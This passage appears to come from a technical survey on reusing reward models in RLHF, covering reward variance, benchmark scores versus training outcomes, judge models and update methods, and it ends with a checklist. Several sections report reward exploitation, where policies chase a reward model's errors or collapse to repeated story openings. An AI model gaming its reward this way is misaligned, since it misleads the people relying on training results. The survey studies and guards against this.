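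For language models, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested several ways of repeating the whole RLHF cycle. The most robust was to pool the preference data from all rounds and restart the policy from its original checkpoint each time. Different ways of combining reward models performed similarly, which suggests that keeping old data may matter more than the choice among them. But because the most robust method also restarted the policy, its robustness cannot be attributed to pooling alone.

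Training the sampler less between rounds also broadens the data and takes less compute, but the evidence for it is thin. It helped relearners in HalfCheetah but made the sampler worse, and it made little difference in the 10 × 10 gridworld. McKinney and colleagues warn that both this remedy and ensembles may fail at a larger scale. HalfCheetah's true reward is close to a linear function of the network's inputs, and the researchers do not know whether failures in more complex tasks, such as the Atari games of Ibarz and colleagues, have the same cause. They also tested the two remedies separately. The HalfCheetah reward model was a single network, so they do not know whether an ensemble would have helped the relearners there.

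### Rewards for single steps

A reward model can also be wrong about behaviour that the data covers well, because comparisons of whole segments leave the reward for each step uncertain. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue that relying on single-step estimates is a major weakness of preference learning, so they never use those estimates on their own.

PAWS works from a fixed set of recordings. It first fits an advantage function, which estimates how much better an action is than the alternatives, so that the function's sum over a segment, A, predicts people's choices. It then gives each segment a weight proportional to exp(A/λ), where a smaller λ favours segments with high A more strongly. Finally, it trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving each action its segment's weight.

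The researchers compared this with weighting each action separately, using the same kind of learned function. Across ten simulated robot-arm tasks with 500 comparisons, the average success rate was 78% with segment weights, and 63% or 67% with single-step weights, depending on the type of network. With 50 comparisons, it was 51–52% with segment weights and 40–44% with single-step weights. The single-step version got much worse as segments grew from one step to about 16, and stayed poor beyond that. McKinney and colleagues used segments of 30 and 50 steps, so errors in assigning reward to steps may well have contributed to their failures. These errors alone cannot explain the HalfCheetah trend, because the segments were equally long at every sampler budget.

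PAWS gives every action in a segment the same weight, so its advantage depends on segments being fairly consistent in quality. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to do better when good and bad actions alternate within a segment. PAWS policies learn only by imitating recorded segments, so they have little opportunity to find spurious high rewards in unfamiliar situations. But this loses some of the usefulness of a reward function, because a new policy also needs the recordings and cannot discover behaviour very different from what they contain.

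## Reusing a reward model to train a different language model

In the robot and gridworld experiments, a relearner started from a random policy. Before RLHF, a language model has already trained on an enormous amount of text, and usually on example answers too (supervised fine-tuning), so it writes sensible answers before it receives any reward. The evidence on reusing reward models for language models therefore mostly concerns switching from one competent policy to another. The clumsy early stage that McKinney and colleagues suspected of causing trouble in HalfCheetah is largely absent.

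RLHF for language models also usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Training maximises the average over prompts of

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting policy and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers written by π. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If the starting policy chooses between two answers with equal probability, a shift to 80% and 20% gives a divergence of 0.19, and a shift to 99% and 1% gives 0.64.

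Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that the main purpose of this KL penalty is to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. That makes sense if the starting policy generated the answers in the preference data. With a reused reward model, the penalty keeps the new policy near its own starting point, which may be far from those answers. The penalty still limits the policy's drift, but the reward model may be inaccurate from the first step.

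### Good benchmark scores, poor training

Most people who reuse a reward model pick one from a public leaderboard. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a leaderboard and tested whether its scores predict success in training. In most of the benchmark, a reward model must score the one good answer above three others, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

For the training test, the researchers used 17 reward models and one starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained this policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient algorithm common in RLHF, and averaged each resulting policy's scores on nine tests. The starting policy averaged 54.1.

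| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after PPO | Best-of-16 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Built on Tulu, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Built on Llama Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |

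(The last two columns average different sets of tests, so they are comparable down the table but not across it.)

The benchmark identified the reward models trained on reversed preferences, but among the nine sound, matched ones it was almost useless for predicting policy scores. The lowest-scoring reward model, at 49.8, produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the highest, at 68.7, produced one that scored 59.8.

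The three reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores but barely improved the policy. This is surprising because Tulu and Llama Instruct both derive from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. Differences in preference data do not explain the result. Of two reward models trained on the same data with the same settings, the one built on Tulu led to a policy score of 60.4, and the one built on Llama Instruct led to 54.5. Weakening the KL penalty did not eliminate this difference.

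Yet the Llama-based reward models were the best at best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. The policy does not change. Here the same Tulu model that PPO started from wrote 16 answers per prompt, so the Llama-based reward models could evidently recognise good answers among those the starting policy wrote. PPO may have failed either because the scores were too close together for the policy to learn quickly, or because training moved the policy towards answers that the reward models overrated. Neither problem affects best-of-N sampling much, because the method needs only a ranking and the answers still come from the starting policy.

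Malik and colleagues advise people to reuse the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than the trained network. This means training a new reward model with the same data and settings, but starting from a model in the policy's own lineage and checking that the data cover the prompts planned for RLHF. If the comparisons are still available, this needs no new labels. For best-of-N, choosing from the leaderboard is reasonable, because benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 performance across 113 reward models.

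The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is narrow. All 17 runs trained the same policy, and the mismatched reward models came from only one other starting model. There were no runs on a Llama Instruct policy, so it is hard to know whether the Llama-based reward models were unsuited to Tulu in particular or bad for PPO in general.

### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the possibility that the scores are too close together. It defines reward variance as the variance of the reward model's scores over the answers a given policy writes to a prompt. Suppose a policy writes two answers equally often. If the reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, the variance is 0.16. If it scores them 0.51 and 0.49, the variance is 0.0001. The reward model ranks the answers the same way in both cases, so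 its accuracy is the same.

Policy-gradient training makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. If all the likely answers have nearly the same score, there is hardly any difference to act on, and the objective is almost flat around the current policy. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

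(reward variance)^(−1/3)

with the variance averaged over the training prompts and measured on the starting policy. An eightfold fall in variance therefore doubles this minimum time, and a thousandfold fall multiplies it by ten. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. Training cannot escape by starting slowly and then speeding up, because low variance also shrinks the higher derivatives of the objective, which prevents the gradient from growing quickly.

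This is a lower bound, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning. The proof also assumes exact gradients and very small steps, while real training estimates gradients from samples.

Reward variance depends on both the policy and the reward model. Suppose a reward model gives one excellent answer a high score and every other answer the same low score. A policy that produces the excellent answer one time in ten will soon produce it more often, while one that produces it one time in a billion will almost always receive the low score and improve very slowly. For a simplified kind of policy, Razin and colleagues prove that there are pairs of reward models where each trains some starting policies much faster than the other does, even when all those policies are equally good to begin with.

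They tested the theory by training a Pythia language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong existing reward model as the ground truth. They made five reward models from different mixtures of comparisons. Some comparisons were on-policy, meaning that they involved answers written by the starting policy, and the rest came from a public data set. Three of the five show the pattern:

| Share of on-policy comparisons | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the public data set |
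|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |

Someone choosing by accuracy on the public data would have picked the reward model with the lowest variance and the worst accuracy on the policy's own answers. Across all six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the public data. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures are rough because there were so few models, five from the mixtures and one designed to rank every pair correctly with very little variance. The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward worked better than training on the ground truth.

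Razin and colleagues then used each of four public reward models to train several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The reward models scored between 65.4 and 90.9 on the original RewardBench. No single reward model, including the most accurate, was best for every policy.

RM-Gemma-2B, the lowest-scoring of the four, had the highest reward variance on every policy, and the learned reward rose fastest when policies were trained on it. But the model was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise to match. This is exploitation, which Ibarz and colleagues also saw on Atari. Longer training may help a policy that learns slowly, but it makes exploitation worse. High variance speeds up learning of whatever the reward model scores highly, including its mistakes, so it helps only if the model is also reasonably accurate on the policy's own answers.

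### Learning from another model's answers

Some reward models are language models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained Qwen3-32B as this kind of judge for maths answers, comparing three sources of training data. They then trained a much smaller policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on each judge's scores for 3,000 hard problems, without access to reference answers, and measured the policy's average score on five maths competitions.

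| Judge | Policy's score |
|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 35.20 |
| Qwen3-32B, no extra training | 41.88 |
| Trained on answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.08 |
| Trained on answers from Qwen3-8B | 40.41 |
| Trained on the policy's own answers | 43.41 |

Training made every judge more accurate on new answers from the same source as its training data. Only the judge trained on the policy's own answers produced a better policy than the judge with no extra training. The differences are small, though, and two of the five competitions account for nearly all of the gap between that judge and the others. Training on another model's answers seems to have added nothing for this policy, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that it does harm.

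The same experiments give mixed support to the advice about lineage. Skywork-Reward-V2, a Llama-based model that was the best public reward model on RewardBench 2, raised the policy only to 35.96, which fits what Malik and colleagues found. But GPT-OSS-120B, a judge from an unrelated family, raised it to 41.29 with no extra training. A strong judge that reasons about each answer can apparently work well across families, at least in maths, where it can check the steps. Lineage probably matters more for a conventional reward model, which outputs a score without reasoning.

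*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared accuracy with usefulness in training on a larger scale, this time for creative writing. The ground truth was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes on stories. It labelled the data for two types of smaller judges. "Thinking" judges reason before choosing the better of two stories, while "Answer-Only" judges choose without reasoning first. The policies then repeatedly wrote pairs of stories and were trained to make the judge's choice more likely.

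The Thinking judges were more accurate at every size, but policies trained with an Answer-Only judge reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The two types of judge were trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the difference. In a cleaner comparison between checkpoints of one Thinking judge, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

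The ratings are somewhat suspect because the reference judge was also an Answer-Only model and may share preferences with the judges that performed better. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger model compare the best stories in two of the settings, it chose the Answer-Only policies' stories in only 42 of 80 cases. In one of these settings, 94% of the Answer-Only policy's stories began with the same line. The study is decent evidence that a few extra points of accuracy on a fixed test set can fail to help training, but weak evidence about which type of judge produces better writing.

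### Updating the reward model during training

If the problem is that the policy's answers differ from those in the preference data, the obvious solution is to collect new comparisons of the policy's answers. Two recent methods try to avoid the cost of collecting them.

Ackermann and colleagues keep the old comparisons and change how much each one counts. Their method, called importance weighting, gives a comparison between answers a and b the weight

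w = π(a)π(b) / (π₁(a)π₁(b))

where π is the current policy and π₁ is the model that wrote the answers. If the current policy is three times as likely to write a and twice as likely to write b, the comparison counts six times as much. Retraining the reward model with these weights makes it fit best where the current policy now is. With unlimited data, the result approaches the best reward model for the current policy that the network can represent, which ordinary training on the old data does not guarantee.

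With long answers, the weights can become enormous or tiny, so a few comparisons would dominate. The researchers therefore raise each weight to the power 0.001 and smooth it further. The power alone reduces a weight of one million to about 1.014, so the correction is very small.

On a summarisation task with a small Pythia model, the share of summaries that the ground-truth reward model scored above the reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6% with the method. Whenever the method retrains the reward model, it also moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy. In a single-run comparison, this change alone accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. PPO scored 59.6%, PPO with only the moving reference point scored 67.5%, and the full method scored 71.7%.

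Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, update the reward model on new answers without collecting new judgements. Their method, SAVE, adds a second output to the reward model that predicts the average score of the policy's answers to each prompt. At every training step, the policy writes a group of answers, and the reward model scores them. SAVE discards answers whose scores are close to the predicted average, then trains the reward model to score the remaining high-scoring answers higher and the low-scoring ones lower. The policy trains on the updated scores.

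SAVE raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. The final policy's win rate also rose, from 51.68% to 54.24% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 30.2% to 33.9% on Arena-Hard. Both tests use a language model to compare answers.

These results can't show which method is better, because the tasks, models and measures differ. Importance weighting relies on genuine preferences but adds no information about kinds of answer that the old data lack. It also requires the probability that the original model assigned to each answer, which is often unavailable when a data set mixes answers from many models. SAVE needs no such probabilities and learns from the answers the policy writes, but the reward model supplies its own labels. If it overrates long answers, they will tend to score above the average, and the update may raise their scores further. SAVE seems better suited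 to a reward model that is roughly right but scores answers too close together, since the update widens the gaps.

The methods in both papers update a reward model while one policy gradually changes. Switching to a different language model can be a much bigger change, and neither method has been shown to repair a reward model whose scores for the new policy's first answers are badly wrong.

### Checking a reward model before reuse

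The cheapest checks use only the new policy's answers and come before any training:

1. **Measure accuracy on the new policy's own answers.** Sample several answers to each of a few hundred prompts from the planned training set, and have people or a trusted judge compare pairs. With 400 pairs and an accuracy near 65%, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. Even a useful reward model may score well below its benchmark accuracy here, because answers from one policy are often similar in quality. The most on-policy reward model of Razin and colleagues managed only 66%. An accuracy close to 50% is a reason to stop and rebuild.
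2. **Measure reward variance.** Score the same answers with the reward model, calculate the variance separately for each prompt and average the results. To compare several reward models, first put their scores on a common scale, since doubling every score quadruples the variance. There is no established threshold, but a value far below that of the other candidates is a warning of slow training.
3. **Do a short training run.** Use the planned algorithm and KL penalty, save checkpoints, and have an independent judge compare their answers with the starting policy's. The judge should preferably share neither a base model nor training data with the reward model. Someone should also read a sample of the answers, because a reader will notice at once if nearly all of them begin with the same line.
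4. **Decide whether to reuse, refresh or rebuild.** The two curves from the short run usually indicate which is appropriate.

| Learned reward | Independent judge's rating | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Reuse the reward model, and keep checking in case the rating starts to fall |
| Rises | Stalls or falls | Refresh it with new comparisons on the policy's latest answers |
| Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Check the optimiser and the KL penalty; if variance is low, refresh or rebuild |

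Refreshing keeps the existing network and adds comparisons of the new policy's outputs to its training data. Importance weighting is a fallback when new labels are too expensive and the original model's probabilities are available. Rebuilding means training a new reward model, starting from a model in the new policy's own lineage, on the old comparisons and preferably some new ones. Rebuilding is the better choice when the existing reward model's accuracy is poor from the start, or when a refreshed reward model still fails the same short run.
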